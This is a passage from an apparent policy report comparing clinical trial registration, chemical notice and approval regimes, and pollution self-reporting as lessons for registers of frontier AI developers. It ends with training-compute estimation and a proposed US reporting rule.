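Suppose a team testing a diabetes drug that does nothing measures blood sugar in three ways, each at three, six and twelve months. If the nine results were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant would be 1 − 0.95^9, or about 37%. Measurements from the same patients tend to be correlated, so the real chance would be lower, but still well above the 5% for a single result chosen in advance.

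The team had planned to use glycosylated haemoglobin, a blood marker of average sugar levels over the previous few months, at six months. That measure shows no effect, but fasting blood sugar at three months happens to look better, so the team makes it the main finding of its paper. If the register entry is "glucose regulation", a reader who compares it with the paper will find nothing wrong, because fasting blood sugar is a measure of glucose regulation. If the entry is "change in glycosylated haemoglobin from baseline to 6 months", the reader can see that both the measure and the timing have changed, and the team has to give its reason, which may be a good one.

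The editors adopted a 20-item form, drawn up by a World Health Organization advisory group, that calls for both a measure and a time. Fewer than a third of the graded entries met that standard. Entries also have to be made early as well as precisely. Sponsors can edit them at any time, so readers need old versions to check what an entry said earlier, and ClinicalTrials.gov archives these.

### Did registration make results more honest?

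The most striking evidence that registration made a difference comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and blood-vessel disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

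Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to report one of those measures as the primary outcome, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

The authors tested several rival explanations. The later trials did not have tougher comparisons, since 64% of them used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Industry involvement should have pushed results the other way. Unpublished failures are also unlikely to explain the change, because sponsors of trials this large nearly always publish.

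Even so, Kaplan and Irvin do not conclude that registration caused the fall. They had few trials, and much else changed around 2000. Routine heart care improved, which left new treatments less room to help. The institute became directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so Kaplan and Irvin could not separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time.

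"Registered" here means registered before publication, which could be years after enrolment. Kaplan and Irvin's list shows that 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, when the registry opened. According to Zarin and colleagues, ClinicalTrials.gov had no field for a primary outcome until October 2004, and at least 11 of the 25 had already been published by then. The registry is very unlikely to have fixed the primary outcome in advance for those trials. Better trial protocols or closer supervision by the institute seem more plausible explanations.

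### Outcome switching in registered trials

Later evidence contradicts Kaplan and Irvin's claim that registration had "essentially eliminated" the opportunity to redefine outcomes afterwards. A 2015 review gathered 27 studies that compared planned outcomes with published ones. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Eight of the studies also examined whether the changes favoured statistically significant results, and found that they did in half of the trials.

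In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), who also summarise that review, checked new trials as they came out. They took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015, and compared each trial's reported outcomes with those planned before it began. They looked first for a public protocol, the detailed plan for a trial, but found one for only 29 trials, so they used the registries for the rest. If a paper declared a change, they counted the outcome as correctly reported.

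Fifty-eight of the 67 trials (87%) had at least one undeclared discrepancy, though some of these were minor. Authors correctly reported 76% of primary outcomes, but 13 trials left out at least one altogether. Authors reported only 55% of the planned secondary outcomes, and they added 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, more than five per trial.

The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. *The Lancet* published most of the letters it received, after an average of 150 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, whose editors had signed the 2005 statement on registration, published none.

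In their replies, *JAMA*'s editors treated inaccurate registry entries as mainly a matter for the people who run the registries. Editors at the *New England Journal* correctly pointed out that any interested reader could compare the documents, but doing so took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial. Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* had a more substantial objection, that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". But the reporting guidelines that Goldacre and colleagues applied allow changes if authors disclose and explain them.

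Editors who would not consider an unregistered trial were therefore willing to publish one that departed from its registration. The rule ensured that trials were registered, but not that anyone compared the registry entries with the published papers. Where a trial had no public protocol, Goldacre and colleagues needed the registry to make that comparison. Registration let outsiders detect outcome switching, which is a gain, though a smaller one than preventing it.

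### Missing results and no fines

The 2007 act required sponsors to post trial results, but many posted them erratically or not at all, according to InSight+ (2020), an Australian medical magazine. US regulators took a decade to issue the final rule that clarified the duty and the penalties, and it took full effect in January 2018.

In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due between March 2018 and September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of the trials, and about a third still had no results, as Steenhuysen reported in a news article on the study. The share meeting the deadline had not improved since July 2018. DeVito and colleagues thought weak enforcement was the likely reason.

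Universities, hospitals and governments were far more likely to break the rules than companies, and trials sponsored by the US government were the least likely to have results on time, according to Cardiac Interventions Today (2020). Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in France, where sponsors posted results within three years for 69% of private-sector trials that ended in 2021 but only 21% of public-sector ones. Deliberate concealment cannot explain all of this, because an academic whose trial failed gains little from doing the paperwork, while a large company can pay staff to do it.

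On 30 March 2026 the FDA tried a new approach, sending messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, responsible for more than 3,000 trials, to remind them of their duty to report results. It also published an estimate that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the law had no results in the registry. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) compares this with an independent tracker's estimate of 21.5%. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, blames the gap on a badly written law that forces FDA staff to search a trial's files to decide whether the trial is covered.

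Both estimates are lower than the one-third that DeVito and colleagues found, so reporting may have improved. The comparison is rough because the estimates cover different sets of trials and, as the law firm King & Spalding pointed out, the FDA did not disclose what period its figure covers. Sponsors that do report are often late. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that the average time to post results exceeded the one-year limit for drugs approved between 2016 and 2024.

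A sponsor that fails to report can lose federal grant money, and the FDA can seek fines that may reach $10,000 a day. The FDA first sends a warning letter, called a pre-notice. If the sponsor does not respond adequately, the FDA can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, and after another 30 days it can seek a fine. As of April 2026, it had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received noncompliance letters in October. The FDA had already sent Duchesnay a letter about a trial of a nausea drug in pregnant adolescents.

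The FDA has never imposed a fine, and the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned it to start. The agency agreed to publish its pre-notices but, citing its discretion, refused to commit to penalties, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. Individual notices seem to get attention. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page lists six from 2021 to 2024, each with a response letter dated about three to ten months later. A response letter does not prove that the sponsor posted the missing results.

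Experts disagree on whether reminders are enough. Till Bruckner, TranspariMED's founder, expects the March messages to bring in hundreds of missing results, because simple nudges from European regulators have worked well. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania thinks the FDA should start fining sponsors. The European evidence is inconclusive. *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an academic study which found that half of all medicine trials in Europe were violating a new transparency law. The European regulator announced measures in July, after 20 health groups complained.

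Outsiders found many of these failures. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford runs a website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, that tracks overdue trials because the FDA does not do so publicly. It can do this because the register is public and each entry has a completion date from which anyone can work out when results are due.

### From trials to models

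The most useful lesson for AI is that registry entries are worth checking later because sponsors file them before they know how the trial will turn out. A developer starting a large training run also does not know exactly what the model will be able to do, and it could declare then which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what result would lead it to hold the model back. The EU's notice can be due early enough, but Article 52 does not require this information. New York's safety frameworks come closer, because a large developer must publish the thresholds at which it would consider a capability dangerous and justify any material change. An outsider could compare those thresholds with the developer's later transparency reports if the thresholds are specific, like a trial outcome registered as "glycosylated haemoglobin at 6 months" rather than "glucose regulation".

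The FDA has had trouble working out which trials the law covers, and New York could have similar trouble with developers. Its register covers companies based on their training compute and revenue, and neither is among the four items in the disclosure statement. But New York's task is much easier, because it will have a handful of developers to check instead of thousands of sponsors. It could examine every filing by hand, and would have less excuse for leaving the law unenforced.

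Other features of trial registration do not transfer so well. Outsiders can tell when a trial's results are overdue because the trial has a start, an end and a set of outcomes, but a model has no completion date. After release, its developer may change what it can do by training it further, connecting it to new tools or letting it use more computing power on each answer, so a declaration filed at the start of training might describe the model poorly a year later. New York deals with part of this by requiring a new transparency report for a substantially modified model, but someone has to decide which modifications are substantial. A fixed schedule, like the state's quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, avoids that decision, though a model can change considerably in three months.

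Listing outcomes in advance is also harder for AI developers. A diabetes trial can specify nearly everything that matters to its main question, while a developer can list only the dangers it already knows about. A register of planned tests could expose a developer that ran one and withheld the result, but it would not reveal a capability that nobody had thought to test.

Trial registries are also backed by checks that an AI register would lack. Most sponsors want to publish, so an editor will probably notice an unregistered trial eventually, whereas a developer can use a model internally for years without submitting it to anyone. Even when a sponsor enters something as vague as "investigational drug" in the registry, an ethics board has normally already seen the full protocol. New York's law requires no comparable review before a developer trains or releases a model.

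## What have chemical inventories caught and missed?

Chemical regulation allows a rough comparison of notice with approval, which trial registries cannot provide, because one US agency ran a notice system for decades and then had to replace it with approval. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical, and could go ahead if the agency did not act in time. Since June 2016, the company has had to wait for EPA's decision. The act covers most industrial chemicals, including solvents and the ingredients of plastics, but leaves pesticides, drugs, food and cosmetics to other laws.

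### The chemicals already on the market

EPA's TSCA inventory lists the chemicals in US commerce. About 62,000 were already in use when the agency began its reviews in 1979, and they went onto the list without testing. In *Chemical Regulation* (2005), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined what had happened to them.

Before EPA could require a company to test an existing chemical, it had to find that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and exposure might be substantial. It also had to find that the existing data were inadequate. Officials often needed test results to make the case for testing, and a testing rule took two to ten years to complete. By 2005, EPA had required tests for 185 of the roughly 82,000 chemicals then on the inventory and had internally reviewed about 2% of the 62,000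 chemicals originally on it.

An inventory entry often showed little more than that a chemical existed. In 1998 EPA looked for public data on the 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest volumes. It checked for data on six basic properties that regulators from different countries had agreed they needed for a first look at toxicity and behaviour in the environment. Data on all six were available for only 7% of the chemicals, and 43% had no data on any of them. EPA then asked companies to volunteer the missing information. Most agreed, but by 2005 about 300 high-volume chemicals still had no company willing to supply it.

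Even good evidence did not guarantee action. EPA reviewed more than 100 studies of asbestos before banning almost all products containing it in 1989. Two years later, a federal appeals court sent parts of the rule back to the agency, partly because EPA had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to protect people. By 2005, EPA had used its main power over existing chemicals against only five substances or groups of substances.

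This record weakens the claim that a register makes later rules possible. EPA had a list of chemicals for a quarter of a century, but the law put a heavy burden of proof on each step beyond listing. A legislature that wants a register of AI developers to support stricter rules would need to give the regulator workable powers to follow up on what it finds.

### Ninety days to object

Before making a new chemical, a company files a premanufacture notice that states the chemical's identity, how the company will make and dispose of it, the expected volume and uses, and likely exposures and releases. New York will ask AI developers for far less in their disclosure statements. The chemical company must also hand over any test data it has, but TSCA does not generally require it to test the chemical first.

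Most companies had no test data to submit. EPA estimated that most notices contained none and that only about 15% contained data on health or safety. Testing could take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A company that tested and found a substantial risk also had to report it immediately, which gave it another reason not to test. New York's requirement that developers summarize risks from internal AI use could similarly discourage them from assessing those risks.

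EPA filled the gap by predicting a new molecule's toxicity from tests of similar molecules. In a 2001 industry study of polymers, these predictions were highly accurate for toxicity to rainbow trout but wrong about a quarter of the time for effects on algae growth. EPA used the predictions to screen notices and gave about 20% of them a full review.

GAO found that EPA's reviews had led to some action on more than 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals submitted, or about 11%. Companies withdrew more than 1,600 notices, sometimes after officials had indicated that EPA would impose controls. EPA issued orders covering over 1,200 chemicals, typically requiring workplace protections or tests once production reached a certain level. For about 570 more, it required a new notice before anyone put the chemical to a significant new use. In 1984 it also banned companies from adding nitrites to four chemicals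 used in metalworking fluids, because the mixture formed a substance that causes cancer in laboratory animals.

These results came from notice combined with a waiting period and a power to object, so they are weak evidence of how a register with neither would work. The withdrawals are also hard to interpret as evidence of danger, because some companies dropped a chemical when its market was too uncertain to justify the cost of tests. EPA raised no objection to the other 89%, but it had too little data to establish that they were safe.

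A notice could also go out of date as soon as production began. Suppose a company told EPA it would make five tonnes a year of a chemical for use in one factory, and later made 500 tonnes for household cleaners. The company would not have to file again unless EPA had issued a rule on new uses of that chemical. EPA issued such rules for only a small percentage of new chemicals.

### Confidential names

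TSCA lets companies claim some of what they file as confidential, sometimes including a chemical's identity. The public inventory then shows a generic name. A 2003 EPA rule, for instance, refers to a "substituted benzenesulfonic acid salt", which gives the chemical family but not the details a chemist would need to draw the molecule. An outsider who knows only that name cannot reliably search for studies of the substance.

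About 95% of premanufacture notices contained at least one confidentiality claim, according to GAO. EPA could share confidential information with other federal officials but generally not with state regulators or foreign governments. Illinois regulators who gained access to it for a study found it useful for deciding which highly toxic substances emergency crews should know about. They also identified companies that had broken state rules by giving information to EPA but not to the state, which suggests that confidentiality had made those rules harder to enforce.

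EPA could reject unjustified confidentiality claims but challenged only about 14 a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of those. The withdrawals suggest that companies often made claims they were unwilling to defend. But officials picked claims that already looked doubtful, so the withdrawal rate can't be used to estimate how many of the rest were unjustified. Industry representatives told GAO that they would accept having to reassert a claim after five years or more.

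The 2016 amendment made confidentiality harder to keep. Most claims now lapse after ten years unless the company renews and justifies them, and in March 2020 EPA set out how it would review claims to hide the identities of chemicals in use, as J. J. Keller's *Historical notes* records. Fewer than 20% of chemicals in commerce had a confidential identity when EPA updated the inventory in 2019, according to an agency statement reposted in NACCHO's *EPA Releases First Major Update to Chemicals List in 40 Years*. The problem is much smaller than the 95% figure might suggest, because a notice could count toward that figure by concealing a single detail, such as a production volume.

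### More than half the list was inactive

For decades EPA added chemicals to the inventory when production began, but companies had no general duty to report when it stopped. By the 2010s nobody could tell from the inventory which chemicals were still in use. The 2016 amendment required EPA to find out. Under EPA's *TSCA Inventory Notification (Active-Inactive) Rule*, companies had to report which chemicals they had made, imported or processed during the ten years ending on 21 June 2016. EPA received more than 90,000 responses.

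The agency's results, published in February 2019, showed that only 40,655 of the 86,228 listed chemicals, or 47%, were active, according to the law firm Kelley Drye (2019). The inventory had made the market look more than twice as large as it was. Even the active count probably overstated how many chemicals were in use at the time, because a chemical counted as active if a company had handled it just once in the previous decade.

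The exercise separated inactive chemicals from active ones without deleting any. Under EPA's 2017 rule, companies have had to notify the agency since August 2019 before bringing back an inactive chemical, and EPA then changes its status to active. By August 2023 the number of active chemicals had risen slightly, to 42,242. But the rule requires only notice, so a company does not have to show that the chemical it brings back is safe, even though that chemical may have entered the inventory in 1979 without a single test.

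New York's two-yearly renewals should keep its register fresher, though they will not reveal which older models a developer still runs.

### When silence stopped meaning yes

Before June 2016, EPA "dropped" about 80% of new chemicals from further review and let them go to market, according to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. The Lautenberg amendment, enacted that month, requires EPA to make a finding on every notice. The company can proceed if EPA concludes that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk. If EPA finds a possible risk or lacks the information to judge, it issues an order that restricts the chemical or blocks it until the company provides more data.

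The table compares what GAO found in 2005 with the notices EPA completed between the amendment and 1 April 2025. The percentages are calculated from the two agencies' counts.

| Outcome | Notice with a waiting period, 1979 to 2005 | Approval, June 2016 to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices counted | About 32,000 submitted | 2,267 completed |
| Company withdrew | 5% | 21% |
| EPA restricted the chemical or required notice of new uses | 6% | 44% |
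| EPA barred the chemical, at least until it had more data | Rare; not counted separately | 1% |
| Company proceeded without new conditions | 89% | 34% |

After the change, companies were therefore much less likely to get a chemical through without conditions. But the figures do not show that the old system missed hundreds of dangerous substances, because the legal test changed along with the default. EPA must now restrict a chemical it knows too little about, whereas before it could let the 90 days run out. The later figures also include some notices for microorganisms and for new uses of existing chemicals. Nobody has followed the restricted and unrestricted chemicals to see how much harm the restrictions prevented.

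The results also varied widely under the same statute. In fiscal 2019, EPA let companies proceed without restrictions in 66% of completed cases and imposed restrictions in 20%. In fiscal 2024, those shares were 19% and 61%. The mix of chemicals may have changed, but probably not enough to explain the reversal, so how officials applied the law seems to have mattered a great deal. An approval rule requires officials to make a decision, but a later administration can decide differently under the same rule.

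EPA still rarely refused chemicals outright, keeping them off the market, at least for a time, in only 23 of the 2,267 cases. In March 2024 a federal appeals court overturned nine of the ten such orders from that fiscal year. In practice, approval differed from notice mainly in the conditions that EPA attached and the chemicals that companies gave up on.

### The queue for approval

The law gives EPA 90 days to decide on a premanufacture notice and lets it extend that by up to another 90. It seldom decides in time. On 28 May 2026, 416 of the 453 chemicals under review had passed the 90-day deadline and 307 had waited more than a year, according to the American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026). Before 2016, a company could start manufacturing if EPA missed the deadline, but now it has to wait for EPA's decision.

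The council, which represents chemical manufacturers, argues that the delays leave factories idle and push companies to develop new materials for chips and batteries abroad. Its count only partly shows who is causing the delay, because some cases are waiting for the applicant. According to EPA, 136 of the 427 notices active on 1 April 2025 were waiting for companies to provide more information or sign a proposed order, and the other 291 were with EPA.

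The amendment increased the number of findings roughly fivefold, by EPA's estimate, and staffing did not keep up. In fiscal 2025 the agency received 154 premanufacture notices but completed 135, despite new funding and staff, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. At that pace, clearing the May 2026 queue would take more than three years, even if no more notices arrived. By mid-2026 EPA had "slightly reduced" its backlog, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update*.

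Companies are also filing less. EPA received 416 premanufacture notices in fiscal 2017 but only 167 in fiscal 2024. The American Chemistry Council links the decline to the amendment and to uncertainty about review times. The timing only partly supports this. In EPA's figures, the sharpest drop came in fiscal 2019, when notices fell from 371 to 178. EPA raised its standard fee for a notice from $2,500 to $16,000 on the first day of that fiscal year. Some companies may have filed early to avoid the increase, and others may have decided that a minor product was no longer worth the fee. Slow reviews probably discouraged some notices too, but these figures aren't enough to separate that effect from the effect of the fee.

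Health and environmental groups see the greater danger in approving chemicals too readily. In August 2026, two of them asked a federal appeals court to review EPA's approval of two chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*, 2026). The same month, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law, warning of harm to children (SEJ, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026). Such groups can challenge a formal approval in court, but they had much less to challenge when EPA simply let the 90 days pass.

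Republicans in Congress tried to speed up the system in 2026. A House draft released in January would have narrowed the health and environmental concerns that EPA could raise about a new chemical (Bloomberg Law, *Draft House Bill Floats Major Changes to Key US Chemicals Law*, 2026) and made it harder for officials to ask for more time (Borst, *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supported targeted reform and blamed the delays on problems in carrying out the 2016 law. A Senate draft followed in February, which concentrated on new chemicals and would have let EPA charge companies fees for another 20 years (Bloomberg Law, *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program*, 2026). Environmental groups called the Senate draft "worse than we could have imagined" (quoted in Borst, *Senate Republicans release draft TSCA reform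 bill*, 2026).

Neither draft became law. *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that, with elections approaching, Congress postponed the amendments and extended EPA's power to charge fees only until 11 December 2026. Democrats then won both chambers for the Congress that begins in January. In *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, Aidala (2026) thinks the outgoing Congress could still renew the fees but is unlikely to change the rest of the law. For now, approval is still required, but it is uncertain how EPA will pay for it.

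An authority that reviewed frontier models would receive far fewer applications than EPA does. It might still face long delays, because each model would take much more work to review than a typical chemical, and reviewers don't have decades of test results on similar models to help them predict its behaviour.

### Europe's "no data, no market"

The European Union tried to solve the shortage of test data by requiring companies to submit data when they register a substance. Its REACH regulation, in force since 2007, requires a company to register any substance, new or existing, that it makes or imports in quantities of at least one tonne a year. At ten tonnes the company must also file a safety report, a requirement that GAO described when REACH was still a proposal. The data requirements rise again at 100 and 1,000 tonnes. A company cannot sell a substance it has failed to register, a principle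 known as "no data, no market". REACH therefore makes companies bear the cost of producing evidence, which the original TSCA had mostly left to the regulator.

Registration under REACH is strict, but it is still a form of notice. The European Chemicals Agency checks that the company's file, called a dossier, contains every required part. If the company hears no objection within three weeks, it can start production. The agency examines the quality of the data only later, for a sample of dossiers. In 2020 the EU raised the minimum sample from 5% to 20%.

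Many companies filed dossiers that were complete in form but inadequate in content. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment screened dossiers for substances in the highest tonnage band and reported in 2015 that more than half failed at least one of the data requirements it examined. The European agency has also found important information missing from most of the dossiers it checked. It chooses many of them because it suspects a problem, so the share of all dossiers that are deficient should be lower, but the German screening suggests it is still high.

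A company might skip an animal study and argue that results for a similar substance are enough. REACH allows this if the company can justify the comparison, and only a specialist can judge whether it has. An automated check can confirm only that the field contains text, which may be as uninformative as the "investigational drug" once entered in a trial registry. A regulator that demanded a detailed safety case from every AI developer would have the same problem unless it had people who could read one critically.

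Before REACH, the EU required test results with notifications of new chemicals. In 1993, EPA and the EU used those results to check EPA's predictions. EPA's methods were good at identifying chemicals that break down slowly in the environment but less good at identifying those that break down readily. EPA could not have learned this from its own notices, because most of them had no test data.

### Do factories report their own pollution accurately?

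Both chemical registers depend on what companies choose to report, and outsiders can rarely check it. The US Toxics Release Inventory is easier to check. Since the late 1980s, factories that use more than a set amount of a listed chemical have had to report each year how much of it they release into the air, water and soil, and EPA publishes the reports. The law does not require permission for these releases, although other laws may limit them.

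Reported air releases fell sharply in the programme's early years, and many people took this as evidence that publicity had shamed companies into cleaning up. To check whether the air had improved, de Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared factories' reports with concentrations measured by EPA's pollution monitors. Large reported drops did not always come with similar drops at the monitors. The comparison is imperfect because monitors also pick up traffic and other sources that do not report, but those sources cannot easily explain their second finding, which came from the numbers themselves.

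In many sets of measurements that range from very small to very large, the share of numbers beginning with the digit *d* is close to log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), a pattern called Benford's law. About 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and less than 5% with 9. Invented or heavily rounded figures often break this pattern. De Marchi and Hamilton reasoned that if the first digits of monitor readings for a chemical became steadily less common from 1 to 9, those in factories' reports for the same chemical should follow a similar pattern. The reports for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not match the readings in this way.

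Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not reporting accurate estimates for those two chemicals. The test cannot show which plants were wrong or whether they were lying. Plants often estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and an engineer who rounds a guess to 500 pounds can disturb the pattern without meaning to deceive anyone. The same kind of test shows no sign of widespread manipulation across the inventory.

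Accuracy can also improve. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) used a change in regulation as a natural experiment and found that factories' lead figures had become more reliable, though they called the improvement a puzzle.

To check reports, EPA staff call the factories that report the largest changes from one year to the next and those that report suspiciously low air releases of chemicals that evaporate easily, according to the agency's *TRI Data Quality*. EPA's *2019 TRI National Analysis* (2021) reports more than 3,400 enforcement actions between the start of the programme and early 2021. These checks work best on factories that are already in the inventory. Officials in Minnesota searched for companies that had failed to report and found many, but most were small polluters, so adding them hardly changed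 the total.

AI regulators have no equivalent of an air monitor for models that a company uses only internally.

### Small quantities

Reporting thresholds reduce paperwork, but they also leave real activity out of a register. The usual thresholds in the Toxics Release Inventory are 25,000 pounds a year for a factory that makes or processes a chemical and 10,000 pounds for one that uses it in some other way. Factories with fewer than ten full-time employees do not have to report.

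Suppose a factory uses 10,200 pounds of a solvent in one year and releases 2,000 pounds of it. The next year it uses 9,800 pounds and releases 1,920. Its releases fell by only 80 pounds, but the inventory shows a drop of 2,000 because the factory now uses too little of the solvent to have to report.

*What do we really know* (Bennear 2008) studied this effect in Massachusetts, which has a similar reporting law. Up to 40% of the apparent decline in the state's toxic releases may have come from factories falling below the thresholds and no longer having to report, according to a research summary published by EPA. Rankings that sorted factories into four groups by their reported releases may have been wrong 45% of the time. The decline is therefore weaker evidence that notification reduces pollution than it first seemed.

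The simplest remedy is to lower the reporting threshold for the substances that matter most. In January 2001 EPA cut the threshold for lead from 25,000 pounds to 100. In December 2006 it relaxed its reporting requirements by letting more factories file a short form certifying that they did not need to give details. GAO's *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities* examined that change, and Congress reversed it in 2009.

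Under TSCA, a company that will make no more than 10,000 kilograms of a new chemical a year can apply for a low-volume exemption instead of filing a premanufacture notice. Review is supposed to take 30 days, though EPA has had a backlog of these applications too. Despite the name, the company still needs EPA's agreement and must keep to the volume limit and any other conditions. Between the 2016 amendment and April 2025, EPA granted about 79% of the applications it completed for this and similar exemptions. According to the American Chemistry Council, certain persistent chemicals, including PFAS, do not qualify.

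An exempt chemical does not join the main inventory in the usual way, so someone who consults only that list may miss it. But EPA knows the chemical exists and who makes it, and the exemption covers only that company, so a second manufacturer has to file for itself. By contrast, a company below the threshold for the Toxics Release Inventory does not report to it at all. If developers of AI models somewhat below New York's limit had to file a short notice, the state would know how many such developers there were without making them meet the duties for larger models.

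## Can reports of computing power show who is training powerful models?

A pollution inspector can check a factory's report against readings from an air monitor. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is evidence of the chips its developer used. A large training run uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks, so the developer has to reserve and pay for the chips and arrange the electricity before it has a model to test. Other companies see parts of this, since the chip maker knows who bought the chips, a cloud company knows who rented them, and the utility knows how much power the building draws.

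Training compute is also easy to report, because an AI developer knows from its own budget roughly how much computing power it will use. Makers of new chemicals, by contrast, mostly had no toxicity data to send EPA.

### Estimating the figure

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) give two ways to estimate training compute. The first starts from the model's design. For a typical large language model,

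C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations, which makes six. The formula suits models that use every parameter on every token. Many newer models use only some of them each time, and P should then count only those.

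Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

This is nearly ten times the EU threshold but 4% below the 10^26 threshold in New York and California. Another 1.7 trillion tokens would take the model past 10^26. New York also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so 4 × 10^24 operations of either would have the same effect.

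The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so the true figure for this model could be anywhere from about 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26. A developer could honestly report a figure below New York's threshold when the true figure was above it.

In the second method, the developer multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their maximum speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. At 40% of that speed, one chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and 50,000 chips do 2 × 10^19 a second. They would pass the EU threshold in under six days and reach 10^26 operations in about 58 days. If each chip rented for $2 an hour, the 58 days would cost about $139 million.

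### A federal rule that never took effect

The United States tried to collect these figures before New York or the EU did. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, the most powerful general-purpose models. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster would also have to report its location and computing power. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from industries that matter to national defence.

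Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, began in January 2024 with a compulsory survey of companies it had identified as likely developers. A survey of that kind can't reveal a developer that the government has not already heard of. In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), under which companies would have to come forward themselves. A US company or individual would have had to notify BIS if it was doing either of two things, or planned to within six months:

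- training a model with more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring, building or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second, whose machines were linked at more than 300 gigabits a second

The order had set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. BIS planned to cover those in a separate survey.

The notice itself would have been a quarterly email. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to correct it. The questions had to cover at least four topics:

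- training under way or planned, and how the company protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they were protected
- the results of red-team tests, in which specialists look for dangerous or faulty behaviour, and what the company had done about them
- anything else that bore on safety, reliability or national security

BIS was interested in tests of abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon, finding and exploiting software flaws, and a model copying itself. The answers would have been confidential. BIS thought at most 15 companies were above the thresholds. It expected new respondents to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the work, or about 333 hours each if there were 15.

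The rule was a notification regime because it did not let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) delay or forbid a training run. But it would have told the government far more than New York's register will. The first email would have identified a planned run, and BIS could then have asked for as much detail as it wanted. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) presented the rule as a way to keep up with the technology and protect national security. BIS's legal argument was narrower. It wrote that it needed to know which models the defence industry could safely use, since the Defense Production Act covers information related to defence.

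Under the quarterly timetable, a company could finish a training run before it had to report it. If a company had decided on 20 April to start the 58-day run described above on 1 May, the run would have ended in late June, but the company's next notice would not have been due until 15 July. Under the EU's two-week limit, the notice would be due by 4 May. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest a first notice once a developer has decided how much computing power to allocate, typically three or four weeks before training. The developer would send more detail when training ended and again when the model was final. They point out that the first notice would provide little information about risk, because there would be no trained model to assess.

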